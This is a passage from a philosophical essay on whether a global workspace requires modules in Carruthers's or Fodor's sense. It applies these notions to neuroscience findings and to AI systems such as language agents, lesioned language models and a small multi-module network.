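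They reject only one form of reuse, in which no single description of what a region represents fits all its uses. They doubt that the same computation could represent one thing on one occasion and something quite different on another.

Anderson's work on fingers and numbers is a useful test. People seem to use some of the same brain circuitry to keep track of their fingers and to represent quantities. He and a colleague suggest that both tasks require storing items in order, and that one circuit does this for both. The circuit would then perform a single operation but represent fingers in one task and numbers in the other. Ritchie and Carruthers could answer that it represents positions in an order in both tasks. If a description that abstract is acceptable, they have little left to reject. If it is not, they need to explain why the systems that use the circuit's output could not determine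 what the circuit represents in each task.

They also suggest that modules may not share parts at all, because fMRI is too coarse to distinguish small neighbouring regions that serve different modules. Anderson objects that there would then be no reuse to reconcile with modularity. He also doubts that finer scans would make the overlaps disappear, because biologists find the same kind of reuse in genes and proteins.

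### Separate from each, but not from all

Anderson argues that the first reply makes massive modularity either false or nearly empty. The thesis would be false if it meant that damage to any part of one module must spare every other module. If it meant only that damage to some parts of some modules can spare other modules, almost everyone would already accept it.

Carruthers could defend a claim between these two, that for every pair of modules some damage would affect one and spare the other. But even this is weaker than it sounds. Suppose three modules each have two parts:

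| | Parts |
|---|---|
| **Module 1** | P and Q |
| **Module 2** | P and R |
| **Module 3** | Q and S |

Losing Q impairs module 1 and spares module 2, while losing R does the opposite, so the two modules doubly dissociate. Modules 1 and 3 also doubly dissociate, through the loss of P or S. Researchers who compared the modules two at a time would find that every pair dissociates. Yet losing a single part never impairs module 1 alone, because P also belongs to module 2 and Q to module 3.

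Carruthers can still appeal to the limiting case, in which cutting the connection between P and Q would disable module 1 and leave both other modules intact. Some real injuries do cut connections. For instance, damage to the pathway from visual areas to language areas can leave people able to write but unable to read what they have written. But strokes and tumours usually destroy whole patches of tissue, including the connections that pass through them, so we cannot learn from most patients whether two modules differ only in their wiring.

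Shared parts also weaken the argument from design, which depends on modules being able to evolve separately. A mutation that changed P would affect both modules 1 and 2, so evolution could change module 1 alone only by changing its connections. Anderson adds that evolution can proceed in small steps without separate modules, by combining existing circuits in new ways and keeping the useful combinations.

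### Zerilli's smaller modules

The philosopher John Zerilli thinks that separate modifiability, the capacity of a system to change while others stay the same, is essential to modularity. Researchers can test for it without studying brain damage. Suppose people memorise a short list of digits and then say whether a test digit was on it. Printing the test digit faintly slows them by 50 milliseconds however long the list is, and each extra item on the list slows them by 40 milliseconds however faint the print is. Seeing the digit and searching the list are then probably separate processes, because the experimenters have changed each without changing the other.

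Zerilli doubts that large composite systems, such as those for language or vision, can meet this standard if they consist of shared circuits. He criticises a notion of "system" modules so undemanding that almost any discovery about the brain could fit it, which is a neuroscientific version of the triviality objection. He thinks the most likely modules are close to cortical columns, small groups of neurons that the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle identified in the 1950s. A column would handle something like one aspect of detecting edges or judging depth.

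Even columns may fail the test, because what a small circuit does can depend on the network around it. If that influence is strong enough, the circuit no longer has a specialised job of its own. Zerilli accepts that some highly practised skills seem to run on their own, but thinks we can explain this without modules dedicated to particular subjects.

If he is right, the brain may contain modules, but not the ones Carruthers describes. A column that helps detect edges cannot work out what Jonas will think if Mara is late. Carruthers can reply that the larger system has its own connections even if it shares all its columns with other systems. Those connections would make it separately modifiable in principle, but he would still have to show that evolution, learning or injury can change them without much effect elsewhere.

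### Modules as groups in a network

Network scientists represent the brain as a set of nodes, such as regions, joined by links. They measure these links to identify modules, which are groups of nodes with many links to each other and few to the rest of the network. This approach is close to Miłkowski's use of near-decomposability.

The physicist Mark Newman devised a widely used measure of how modular a network is. As *Moving Forward (and Beyond) the Modularity Debate* explains, it compares the number of links inside groups with the number one would expect if the links were placed at random. For a network with L links, the score is

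Q = Σ [Lc/L − (dc/2L)²]

where Lc is the number of links inside a group, dc is the number of link ends attached to the group's nodes, and the sum runs over all the groups.

Six regions, for example, might form two groups of three. Each region is linked to both others in its group, and one more link joins the groups. Each group then has three of the seven links inside it and seven of the fourteen link ends. It therefore contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, to Q, which makes Q about 0.36. Together, the groups contain six links, compared with the 3.5 expected by chance. Q would be zero if they contained only as many links as expected by chance.

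Stanley and De Brigard (2016), in *Modularity in network neuroscience and neural reuse*, argue that such methods can find specialised, cooperating subsystems in a way consistent with neural reuse. The links can stand for nerve fibres or for correlations between the activity of different regions, and these correlations change with the task. A region might therefore belong to one group while a person remembers a list and to another while they listen to music.

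This lets researchers measure degrees of separateness, but separateness in this sense is not quite dissociability. A correlation does not show which region affects the other, or whether either could work if the other were damaged. *Moving Forward (and Beyond) the Modularity Debate* acknowledges that a high score also does not show that evolution could change the groups independently. Anderson does not object to modules in the network sense, because they can share members across tasks and need not have a fixed function, but he denies that they are the modules evolutionary psychologists have in mind.

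Carruthers can therefore keep dissociability, but in a weaker form than the hi-fi analogy suggests. Ordinary brain injuries show that a few large abilities, such as grammar and causal reasoning, are clearly separable. Most of the other modules he proposes may be separate only in their wiring, so that a change to one would usually have some effect on its neighbours. The size of that effect has to be measured for each pair of modules, and for most pairs nobody has done so.

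## What a global workspace requires of its specialised systems

If most of Carruthers's modules are separate only in their wiring, they may still be separate enough for a workspace to connect. That depends on what workspace theory requires of these systems, and its supporters, including Carruthers, have written far more about the workspace than about the systems around it. In *The Global Workspace*, a post for a philosophy blog, he describes how contents enter the workspace and what people can then use them for, but he does not say what the systems involved must be like.

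### How theorists describe the processors

Baars described his processors as unconscious specialists that work in parallel. The neuronal version is a little more specific. Mashour and colleagues call the processors "localized, specialized, and modular" areas of the cortex, which handle perceptual, motor, memory and evaluative information. In *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, each processor has its own set of computations and occupies a restricted network of neurons. A 2026 survey, *From cacophony to hierarchy*, still describes specialised unconscious modules working in parallel.

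These descriptions resemble three or four of Fodor's nine features. Specialisation is similar to domain specificity, although a system for memory or evaluation has to deal with every kind of subject. Localisation is similar to fixed neural architecture, and unconscious processing to limited central accessibility. Dehaene and Naccache also mentioned automatic operation. Theorists rarely define a processor by encapsulation, the feature Fodor thought most important.

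One exception is *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?*, which describes the theory's specialised networks as working "encapsulated". In the paper, this means that the networks exchange information only along hard-wired or acquired pathways that serve their task. This is weaker than Fodor's encapsulation, because a person could acquire a pathway that brought in the kind of knowledge Fodor thought a module could not use.

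Others explicitly reject Fodor's standard. In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel uses "module" for a process that operates largely in isolation, even if it isn't a module in Fodor's full sense. He also notes that a workspace theorist can allow modules to communicate unconsciously with one another. Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who drew up an influential list of signs of consciousness in AI systems in 2023, say that modules need not be encapsulated or have components of their own. They think the theory is mainly about the process that integrates the modules, so the modules' exact nature matters less.

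Mashour and colleagues require more of specialised systems than Carruthers does, since he dropped the requirement that they be localised. But they are describing the human brain, and other workspaces may not need every feature of human processors. To tell which features are required, we need attempts to say what any system with a global workspace must have.

### The published conditions

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, compare three such attempts before making their own. One is the list by Butlin and colleagues. Another comes from VanRullen and Kanai (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, who explain how engineers could build a workspace out of existing neural networks. The third comes from Juliani, Kanai and Sasai (2022), in *The Perceiver Architecture is a Functional Global Workspace*, who argue that engineers had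 already built one without meaning to. All four lists also have conditions about other matters, such as attention. Their clauses about modules are short:

| | Clause about modules | What it adds to "several modules" |
|---|---|---|
| **Butlin and colleagues** | Multiple specialised systems that can operate in parallel | Specialisation and parallel operation |
| **VanRullen and Kanai** | Two or more independent specialised modules, each with a high-level latent space | Specialisation, independence and a code of its own for each module |
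| **Juliani and colleagues** | A workspace that can interact with a dynamic set of modules | A set whose members can change |
| **Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini** | A set of parallel processing modules | Parallel operation |

None of these clauses refers to dissociability, encapsulation or innateness. VanRullen and Kanai define a module as a specialised system that operates independently of the workspace and can connect to it when needed. This independence differs from dissociability, because two modules that always broke down together could still meet the definition, as long as both could run without the workspace.

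A latent space is a compact code for the main features of a system's inputs, such as the shapes of objects or the meanings of words. If each module has its own code, the workspace has to translate between these codes. Carruthers's definition has no such requirement, since a system can have a function and break down independently of other systems no matter what code it uses.

Juliani and colleagues depart furthest from Carruthers. In their view, what counts as a module in the brain at a given time depends on the activity of groups of neurons across several regions. Carruthers rejected the idea of temporary modules. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also doubt that the set of modules has to change. They imagine a conscious system whose workspace connects to different modules at different times. Engineers then make all the connections permanent but leave some inactive. It is hard to believe that consciousness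 would vanish when they installed the last connection.

There is no agreement on how many modules a workspace needs. VanRullen and Kanai set the minimum at two, but they list as an open question when integrating two, three or more senses becomes a global workspace.

### What each role requires

In global workspace theory, specialised systems produce content, compete to get it into the workspace, receive broadcasts and work in parallel. None of these roles seems to require a system to be innate. VanRullen and Kanai suggest using networks already trained to recognise objects, process language or control movement as the specialised systems. Similarly, a learned ability to read can supply the workspace with words, just as an innate ability to recognise faces could supply it with faces.

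**Producing content.** An experiment by Juliani and colleagues suggests that the systems that feed a workspace don't strictly need different functions. They tested the Perceiver, a neural network in which many inputs share a small central store. A single visual network processed each image, and the researchers divided its output into four "visual modules" with the same function, one for each quarter of the image.

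In one task, the model had to name a digit that always appeared in the same quarter during training but in a different quarter during the test. The full Perceiver scored 93 per cent, while a version that had to take in the modules in a fixed order scored 8 per cent. The Perceiver succeeded because it could use any quarter in place of any other, which is almost the opposite of specialisation. If its central store is a workspace, the systems that feed a workspace need to have different information but not different functions. Butlin and colleagues could reply that these four modules are not specialised systems, but then they need to say how different two systems' jobs must be for the systems to count as specialised.

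Competition for entry to the workspace does not require separate functions either. In binocular rivalry, experimenters show a different image to each eye, and the person's experience alternates between the two images. Both images come through vision, so two contents from a single specialised system can compete.

Competition requires that one signal be able to grow stronger while the others stay the same. Baars suggested that signals have different levels of activation and that several modules can work together to boost one of them. A signal also needs positive feedback from the systems that receive it to stay in the workspace. In VanRullen and Kanai's design, the workspace sends out a query that depends on the current task and admits the module whose reply matches best. An especially striking input has a "master key" that gets it in whatever the task.

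Both accounts need signals that vary separately, but this doesn't require systems that break down separately. Two patterns of activity in the same group of cells could differ in strength even if no injury could remove one and spare the other. Competition matters less when there are few systems. *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace* (2023) describes a model that connects only two kinds of input and leaves out competition between modules.

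As for encapsulation, a current task can affect which signal wins only by changing how strong the signals are. According to Mashour and colleagues, nobody has yet found an area of the cortex where attention doesn't affect how strongly neurons fire. So a person's goals can influence processors in some ways. This doesn't refute Fodor, who could say that attention selects what a module works on without changing how it works.

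To receive a broadcast, a system has to be able to take in what other systems have produced. In VanRullen and Kanai's example, a person sees a tiger, and the workspace translates the visual result into the codes of the other modules, which yields the word "tiger" and a plan to run away. Only the modules connected to the workspace at that moment act on the translation, so the person may run without saying anything.

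Even sensory systems seem to receive broadcasts. Mashour and colleagues describe a study in which researchers could tell from activity in visual areas whether people had consciously heard a sound. In mice, researchers blocked the signals that a motor area sends back to the area for touch. This weakened the later part of that area's response to a touch and prevented the mice from perceiving it.

A system that could use only its own senses and its own database could not make use of what the workspace broadcasts. But a system could treat each broadcast as one more input and still have no access to other information elsewhere in the mind. Carruthers made this argument in 2003 to defend his proposed module for understanding other minds.

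A specialised system that received information only from the workspace would come close to wide-scope encapsulation. Any information in the mind might eventually reach it, but only a little at a time, because the workspace holds so little. This limit would provide some of the frugality that Carruthers thinks tractable processing requires, however the receiving systems worked internally. It would not be enough by itself, since a system that searched memory on its own could still consult far too much information.

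Theorists disagree about how many systems must receive broadcasts. Butlin and colleagues, like VanRullen and Kanai, say all of them must. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require only "sufficiently many". They doubt that a conscious system would become unconscious if it gained one module that could send information to the workspace but not receive any. If they are right, even a strictly Fodorian module could belong to a workspace system as a contributor, as long as enough of the other systems could receive broadcasts.

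**Working in parallel.** Specialised systems must be able to work at the same time, without waiting for the workspace. Mashour and colleagues report that auditory areas can still respond to an unexpected sound during sleep or coma, but that a later response, to a violation of the overall pattern of sounds, occurs only when the person is conscious. So at least some auditory processing continues without the workspace.

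Weak modules might fail this requirement. Ritchie and Carruthers allowed that two modules could differ only in their connections. Such modules would still be dissociable, but if they shared a part that could do only one thing at a time, they would have to operate one at a time. Dissociability therefore doesn't guarantee parallel operation, which appears in two of the four clauses in the table.

### Separation before broadcast

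These roles do not require Fodor's encapsulation, but they seem to require some separation between systems. If every system could already access every other system's results, a broadcast would give none of them new information. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2023) comes close to this argument when he observes that an AI system with enough capacity might make large amounts of information available to many subsystems, and would then need no special workspace.

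In *Mind the gap*'s account of the theory, Baars's specialists exchange information only through the workspace. That is probably too strict, since vision and the control of movement can cooperate on a routine task without a broadcast. The psychologist Paul Rozin, quoted in *The conscious access hypothesis*, gave an evolutionary reason to expect some separation between systems. He argued that a specialised ability is at first tightly wired into the system it evolved to serve, so other systems can't use it.

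This separation differs from Fodor's encapsulation in what happens after the broadcast. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a viewer who has measured the lines is conscious that they are equal, so on workspace theory this information has been broadcast. The visual system still cannot use it. A workspace requires only that a system lack other systems' results until they are broadcast. If all the systems were like vision in this case, no broadcast could help them.

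The two limits also apply to different information. Fodor was mainly concerned with a person's stored beliefs and expectations, whereas the argument about broadcast concerns the results other systems have just produced. A system might have free access to a large store of general knowledge and still have no access to what the eyes detected a moment ago.

The separation may simply reflect the number of links needed to connect every system directly to every other. If ten systems connect directly to one another, each needs a link to the other nine, which makes 90 one-way links. If they communicate through a workspace, each needs one link to it and one from it, which makes 20. For 100 systems, the figures are 9,900 and 200. Butlin and colleagues make the general point that pairwise communication becomes resource-intensive as a system grows. If each system has its own code, a workspace also reduces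 the translation needed, because each system translates only to and from the shared code.

Connecting n systems directly to one another takes n(n − 1) one-way links, while connecting each of them to and from a workspace takes 2n. The two numbers are equal when n is three, and with only two systems the workspace requires more links. This suggests that saving links is no reason to build a workspace for two or three systems, though it doesn't settle how many modules a workspace must have.

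A shared channel has drawbacks, because systems have to take turns using it and damage to it affects all of them. *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* suggests that the brain reduces the risk from damage by using several units to gather information and several to broadcast it. Ten systems, each with links to and from two separate hubs, would still need only 40 links, fewer than half as many as in the pairwise arrangement.

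A workspace could be useful even if its systems lacked no information. The argument from separation leaves this out, because it assumes that the purpose of broadcasting is to supply missing information. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini list four things that consciousness does according to the theory: it picks out important information, makes the mind's picture of the world coherent, coordinates different systems and helps to correct errors. Ten colleagues who can all read one another's notes may still need somebody to decide which problem they will work on together. Similarly, a broadcast could get ten systems with full access to one another to work on the same thing at once.

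The systems must be separate from one another if a broadcast is to inform them, but perhaps not if it only has to coordinate them. In practice the difference may be small, because a system that could consult everything would still have to find what mattered, and might find it too late to act. A workspace needs systems that do not already use one another's results, either because they can't or because searching for them would take too long.

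A global workspace could help to create the division of labour that it seems to require. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, Goyal and colleagues (2022) had the modules of a neural network compete for a shared channel with limited capacity. They found that this limit encouraged the modules to specialise.

### Systems that fail together

Dissociability is harder to defend as a requirement. Suppose engineers train one neural network to recognise objects, interpret speech, plan movements and retrieve facts, and every connection matters equally to all four jobs. They run four copies at once, one for each job, all reading their connection strengths from the same stored file. Each copy produces its own results, competes for a small workspace and receives what the others have sent. Any damage to the file harms all four abilities equally.

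This arrangement meets all four clauses about modules, or could easily be made to, yet its abilities do not dissociate. None of the four groups makes this argument, but Butlin and colleagues come close when they say that modules do not need dedicated components.

A defender of dissociability could fairly reply that the engineers can still cut the line that carries one copy's results to the workspace. The other three would go on working, much as in Ritchie and Carruthers's case of modules that differ only in their connections. This shows that a workspace needs outputs it can select separately. But cutting the line leaves the ability to interpret speech intact and only prevents the rest of the system from using the result. If that is enough for dissociability, any system with its own output is dissociable, and evidence from brain injuries is no longer needed to show this.

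Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend the need for modules with another thought experiment. They imagine a conscious system made up of parallel processing modules and a workspace, then remove the modules. They report "no strong intuition" that what remains would be conscious, so they keep modules as a condition, although they use similar thought experiments to reject several other conditions.

The result is less informative than it looks, because we can lack a strong intuition that a system is conscious without having good reason to think it isn't. Removing the modules also removes everything that supplies the workspace with content or could use a broadcast. A better test would replace the modules with one large, undivided system that did all their work. If the workspace still received a stream of content and guided what the system did, it would be much less obvious that anything essential had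 been lost.

Even if a workspace needs several modules, they can be extremely simple. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, discusses a suggestion that two neurons connected to a small recurrent network would meet the theory's functional criteria. In a recurrent network, signals can travel in loops and sustain themselves. Each of the two neurons has a function and can die while the other survives, so each is a module in Carruthers's weak sense. Workspace theorists generally resist the conclusion that such a network would be conscious, which implies that they think consciousness requires something more.

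A stricter test of modularity would not necessarily require specialised systems to have complex abilities. Miłkowski's requirement that a change in a module make a detectable difference to the whole organism excludes single neurons in people, but in a network this small the loss of one neuron would certainly make a difference. The two neurons are already about as separate as specialised systems can be, but they have no complex abilities. Of the four clauses, only VanRullen and Kanai's demand for a high-level latent space comes close to setting a minimum level of ability.

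## Applying the weak notion to AI systems

Carruthers and the workspace theorists both set weak requirements for what counts as a module. Four kinds of AI system show how much those requirements exclude. Two are kinds of language agent, a program that pursues goals using a large language model together with memory and control code. The third is a language model on its own, whose internal parts specialise during training, and the fourth is a group of small networks that can communicate only through a shared channel.

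### Two agents built around a language model

In 2023 the computer scientist Joon Sung Park and colleagues populated a simulated town called Smallville with language agents. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe them, each agent received text descriptions of its surroundings and kept all its observations, beliefs about itself and its neighbours, goals and plans in a single file called the memory stream. A language model, GPT-3.5, scored each entry for importance. When the agent had to act, a retrieval function ranked the entries by importance, recency and relevance to the situation, and passed only the highest-ranking ones to the model. The agent could also "reflect" by having the model pose and answer questions about recent events and add the answers to the file.

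These agents perceived, remembered and planned, but no large part of them did only one of these things. Every kind of information went into the same file, and the same model processed it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore doubt that the agents had parallel modules. They also point out that information didn't have to compete for a place in the memory stream, because all of it got in. The retrieval function restricted only the flow of information out of the stream.

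The weak notion may count more things as modules than they do. An engineer could delete the code for reflection and leave planning in place. Reflection would then count as a weak module, because it has its own function and can fail separately, even though it consists of a few instructions to a model that also does everything else.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini redesign the agent without changing the language model. They replace the single file with a central workspace and three modules:

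- The perception module receives observations and rates how salient each one is.
- The belief module stores beliefs, rates their importance and draws further conclusions from them.
- The desire-and-plan module stores desires and plans, rates the desires and generalises from them to new ones.

From time to time, a competition function selects 50 items that may enter the workspace. Ten are the most salient observations. The other 40 are beliefs, desires and plans, which the function ranks much as the retrieval function did.

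Suppose an agent notices smoke from a frying pan, and the function adds three scores out of ten. The belief that water makes an oil fire worse, which is old but relevant, might score 6 for importance, 1 for recency and 9 for relevance, or 16 in total. The desire to finish a painting might score 8, 5 and 1, or 14. If only one place remained, the belief would take it. Importance measures the strength of the module's own signal, while relevance depends on what the agent is currently dealing with, so the function allows for both bottom-up and top-down attention.

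The workspace then works out a coherent plan, chooses an action and sends the results back to the belief module and the desire-and-plan module. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that this agent would meet all their conditions for a workspace and that engineers could easily build it with existing technology.

### Modules that share a language model

The three modules have different functions. On Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's account, whether a stored sentence counts as a belief or a desire depends on the role the agent's architecture gives it, so the same words could express either.

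It is harder to say whether the modules are separate, because all three may run on one language model. Sharing a model matters a great deal for dissociability, although Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say it would not matter for their purposes if an agent used several models, or hand-written code for some tasks. If each module had its own model, engineers could damage the one behind the belief module and leave perception and planning intact, whereas damage to a shared model would impair all three.

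Neither Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini nor Carruthers asks whether one language model can supply several modules in Carruthers's sense, so any answer has to extend their work to a new case. Ritchie and Carruthers allow two modules to share every processing part, as long as the parts connect differently. In the redesigned agent, the language model is a shared part. The control code sometimes sends it observations and returns the result to the perception module, and sometimes sends it beliefs and returns the result to the belief module. The modules are dissociable by this standard, because deleting the code that sends beliefs to the language model would stop the belief module from drawing conclusions but leave the other two modules working.

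The same reasoning may count far too many things as modules. The modules differ partly in their prompts, the instructions given to the model along with the text it has to process. One module might be prompted to rate how salient an observation is, and another to infer what follows from a belief. If every new prompt made a new module, a model that translated a menu and then checked a sum would gain two modules. But a prompt seems more like an input than a connection, just as a calculator does not contain separate tax and baking modules because an accountant and a baker both use it.

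Carruthers can exclude most such cases because he does not count temporary modules. Translating one menu is a single event, but the agent's code gives the model the same instruction whenever an observation arrives and always stores the result in the same place, so this recurring arrangement might count as a module. The module would then consist of a prompt, a file and a few lines of code, with nearly all the processing taking place elsewhere, and an engineer could add one for a topic as narrow as birthdays in an afternoon.

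Ritchie and Carruthers also require that a single description of what a shared part represents fit all its uses, which might exclude the agent. The agent might use its language model to rate the salience of smoke, infer that a neighbour is angry and turn a wish for coffee into a plan. "Text and what is likely to follow it" describes all three uses, but it would also describe any other use of the model, so the requirement would exclude nothing if a description that broad were allowed. "The salience of events" is more informative but fits only the first use. If the description must be that specific, a general-purpose model cannot be the shared part of several modules.

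A defender could reply that different prompts activate different parts of the model, and that each part represents the same sort of thing whenever it is active. The agent would then have modules because the language model has them, and these modules might not match the ones the engineers labelled "perception" and "belief".

Fewer of the agent's parts count as modules under near-decomposability. Just as Miłkowski finds one set of processes behind handwriting with different pens, we would find one language model behind the agent's three tasks. The parts of the model interact billions of times during each request, but exchange only a few sentences with the files and the control code. The agent therefore divides most naturally into the model and everything else. If each module had its own model, the natural divisions would match the labels.

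### Specialisation inside a language model

Engineers usually train a language model as a whole, without assigning functions to its parts. To find out whether the parts have specialised anyway, researchers disable some of them, often by setting their values to zero, and test which abilities get worse. Unlike neurologists, they can choose exactly what to damage and can repair it afterwards.

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports the effects of removing parameters from six models. When the researchers removed a core shared by all the languages, about 1 per cent of the parameters, the models' overall performance collapsed. Removing parameters that mattered mainly for one language caused more selective impairments, and the models still worked overall.

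The researchers also used the models' internal activity to predict activity in people's brains. Lesions specific to English or French weakened these predictions more for English and French participants than for Chinese ones. English and French therefore seem to share parts in these models that Chinese relies on less, and all three languages depend on the core. This fits a weak notion of dissociability that comes in degrees, but not the idea that languages are fully separate units.

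In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) tried to produce aphasia in five language models, each with about a billion parameters, by setting parameters to zero. They scored 112,426 outputs for clinical symptoms. Every symptom they tested for appeared, but the patterns were mostly unlike those of human patients.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more targeted search for groups of attention heads whose loss would make a model's answers resemble those of people with aphasia. Attention heads are components that carry information from one place in a text to another. The search covered 11 models and two tasks, one about Cinderella and one about sandwiches. Its three targets were aphasia in general, Broca's aphasia and Wernicke's aphasia. It succeeded in 54 of the 66 combinations of model, task and target. In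 the other 12, the damaged models' output was scrambled in a way unlike aphasia.

The heads in each group worked together. Restoring all of them while the model read its prompt reversed 53 of the 54 lesions. Restoring a single head usually removed the aphasia-like symptoms too, but 80 per cent of the resulting answers were scrambled and only 13 per cent resembled healthy speech.

These heads seem to form a circuit, but the results do not show that they form a module for language. The search picked whichever heads produced the right symptoms, so the group may not be a natural division of the model. To establish a dissociation, researchers would also have to show that the same damage spares other abilities.

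*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) makes a similar criticism of earlier claims that language models contain a "language network". In one case, researchers had not checked whether damaging the model affected language selectively. In another, they had used a test borrowed from neuroscience to locate supposed language neurons, but these may have been outliers whose loss disrupts the model in general. Zeroing a unit can do harm that has little to do with the unit's normal function. The paper recommends looking for circuits that are sufficient for a task as well as necessary.

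Some language models are divided into parts by design. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) compares a model whose router chooses 8 of 64 experts with a conventional model of the same depth, trained on the same text. The researchers switch off one unit at a time and measure how accuracy changes on different points of grammar. This is a good test of whether built-in divisions make abilities easier to damage separately. However, an expert may have no describable job of its own, in which case it is not a weak module.

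A language model might have a workspace even if its modules are hard to find. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied models made by Anthropic, chiefly Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token, they calculated the direction in the model's internal activity that, on average across many contexts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Together, these directions make up what they call the J-space, which contains concepts that the model is ready to report. They found that the model also uses these concepts for silent reasoning.

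Anthropic also published invited comments on the study, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In their contribution, Dehaene and Naccache discuss an experiment in which the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", but continued the passage in Spanish.

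Gurnee and colleagues also disabled the 1 per cent of attention heads that seemed most specialised in relaying J-space contents. The model then reported concepts planted in its activity in 9 per cent of cases, down from 54 per cent. Its top prediction for the next token changed in only 5 per cent of positions. This is good evidence that the relay can fail while much of the model goes on working, but it doesn't show that specialised systems within the model can be separated from one another.

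Dehaene and Naccache infer that training produced a division between encapsulated modules and a workspace. The evidence supports a workspace but not encapsulated modules. Gurnee and colleagues found "no obviously separable input processors" and do not claim that the processing outside the J-space consists of encapsulated modules.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long are more cautious in their comment. They accept that the model has a privileged set of representations it can report and reason with, but are less sure that these form a unified stream. A traditional workspace would also have to connect modules. If a language model is instead a mass of circuits, some simple and some sophisticated, it is unclear which of them a broadcast must reach to be global. They add that the traditional picture may not be true of the brain either.

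### Networks joined only by a shared channel

In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, Diaoxuan He and Linqian Wu (2026) built AFGW, a language model with only 6.9 million parameters and four modules that are easy to find. One module reads only records of who is holding which object, and another reads only records of where each person is. The other two have no memory and only compete for the workspace. The modules can communicate only through messages shared in each round of processing. Every module writes a message, the system mixes the messages according to learned weights, and all the modules receive the result before the next memory lookup.

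The two modules with memories have different functions and databases of their own. When He and Wu switched off the workspace, the system lost at most 2.3 percentage points on questions that one module could answer alone, but 69 to 78 points on questions that needed both. So each can do its own job without input from the other, as a weak module should. The two modules without memories are more doubtful cases, because they have no obvious function apart from competing.

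A system may have modules and a channel between them and still not use the channel as workspace theory describes. Suppose someone asks AFGW where the football is, and it answers correctly. The module that stores who has the ball might have sent that person's name, which the other module looked up in its own records. Or it might have sent the final answer, which the other module passed on. Cutting the channel would cause an error in both cases.

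He and Wu distinguish these possibilities by swapping one message. In the first input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They run the system on the first input but insert the message that the first module wrote for the second. There are three possible answers:

- "Room" means that the receiving module ignored the new message.
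- "Kitchen" means that it relayed an answer already contained in the message.
- "Hospital" means that the message identified Bill and the receiving module looked him up in its own records.

Workspace theory predicts the last of these, because on that theory specialised systems use what they receive. In 2,048 such cases, AFGW gave the answer that combined both sources 97 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when He and Wu left the messages unchanged. The message worked by changing what the receiving module looked up in memory. When He and Wu restored the module's original memory queries, the effect disappeared in all but one case.

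They had checked the method on small networks that they built either to relay answers or to combine information, and it identified the right process in all 4,096 cases. One of the other trained networks with workspaces hardly used its broadcast. Two more differed only in their training data, yet one relayed answers and the other combined information. Both were equally accurate, and cutting the channel affected them equally. A definition of modules based on design alone would also treat these two networks alike, although only one uses its workspace as the theory describes.

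### Comparing the verdicts

The results so far depend on which notion of a module one applies:

| System | What each candidate module has to itself | Weak notion | Nearly decomposable | Fodorian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smallville agent** | A procedure | Arguably | No | No |
| **Redesigned agent, one language model** | A prompt, a file and connections | Yes, if connections are enough | No | No |
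| **Language model alone** | Overlapping groups of units | Partly | Doubtful, and not yet measured | No |
| **AFGW's two readers** | A memory and an internal state | Yes | Probably | Nearly |

The agents' modules are not Fodorian, because each relies on a general-purpose model that brings everything it has learned to every task. AFGW's readers come close to being Fodorian, since each consults a private memory about one kind of subject. Whether they are fully encapsulated depends on whether a broadcast counts as a new input or as outside information that interferes with the reader's work.

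The weak notion excludes none of these systems outright. Stricter notions exclude some, but AFGW, whose world contains only four objects, four people and four places, meets them better than Claude does. This seems the wrong way round if a workspace matters because it coordinates sophisticated abilities. Butlin and his co-authors now state the module condition in terms of subsystems "capable of sophisticated internal computational work". That wording would probably exclude AFGW, but by requiring ability rather than more separation.

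People with a permissive view can accept the redesigned agent as it stands, because it has several sources of information, a selective workspace and several systems that use what the workspace sends. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that both the usefulness of consciousness and our judgements about imaginary cases favour undemanding conditions. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers adds that if a workspace is necessary, engineers can extend language models to include one.

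An agent that runs for months will accumulate more text than its language model can take in at once, so something will have to select what the model reads. For an agent with a small memory, a sceptic might object, with some force, that the engineers create the problem that the workspace solves. The model could read all the agent's observations, beliefs and plans together, and it lacks some of them only because the code keeps them in separate files.

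Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, doubts the whole procedure of checking AI systems against the theory. He discusses a self-driving car that Dehaene and two colleagues imagined in 2017, with several input and output modules, a memory store and a central hub. By his account, such a car would meet the theory's minimal criteria, but most theorists would hesitate to call such a simple system conscious. He calls this the problem of minimal instantiation.

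A stricter notion of a module would not solve Schwitzgebel's problem. Engineers could give each of the car's modules its own computer and private database, and the car would then satisfy even Fodor's main requirement.

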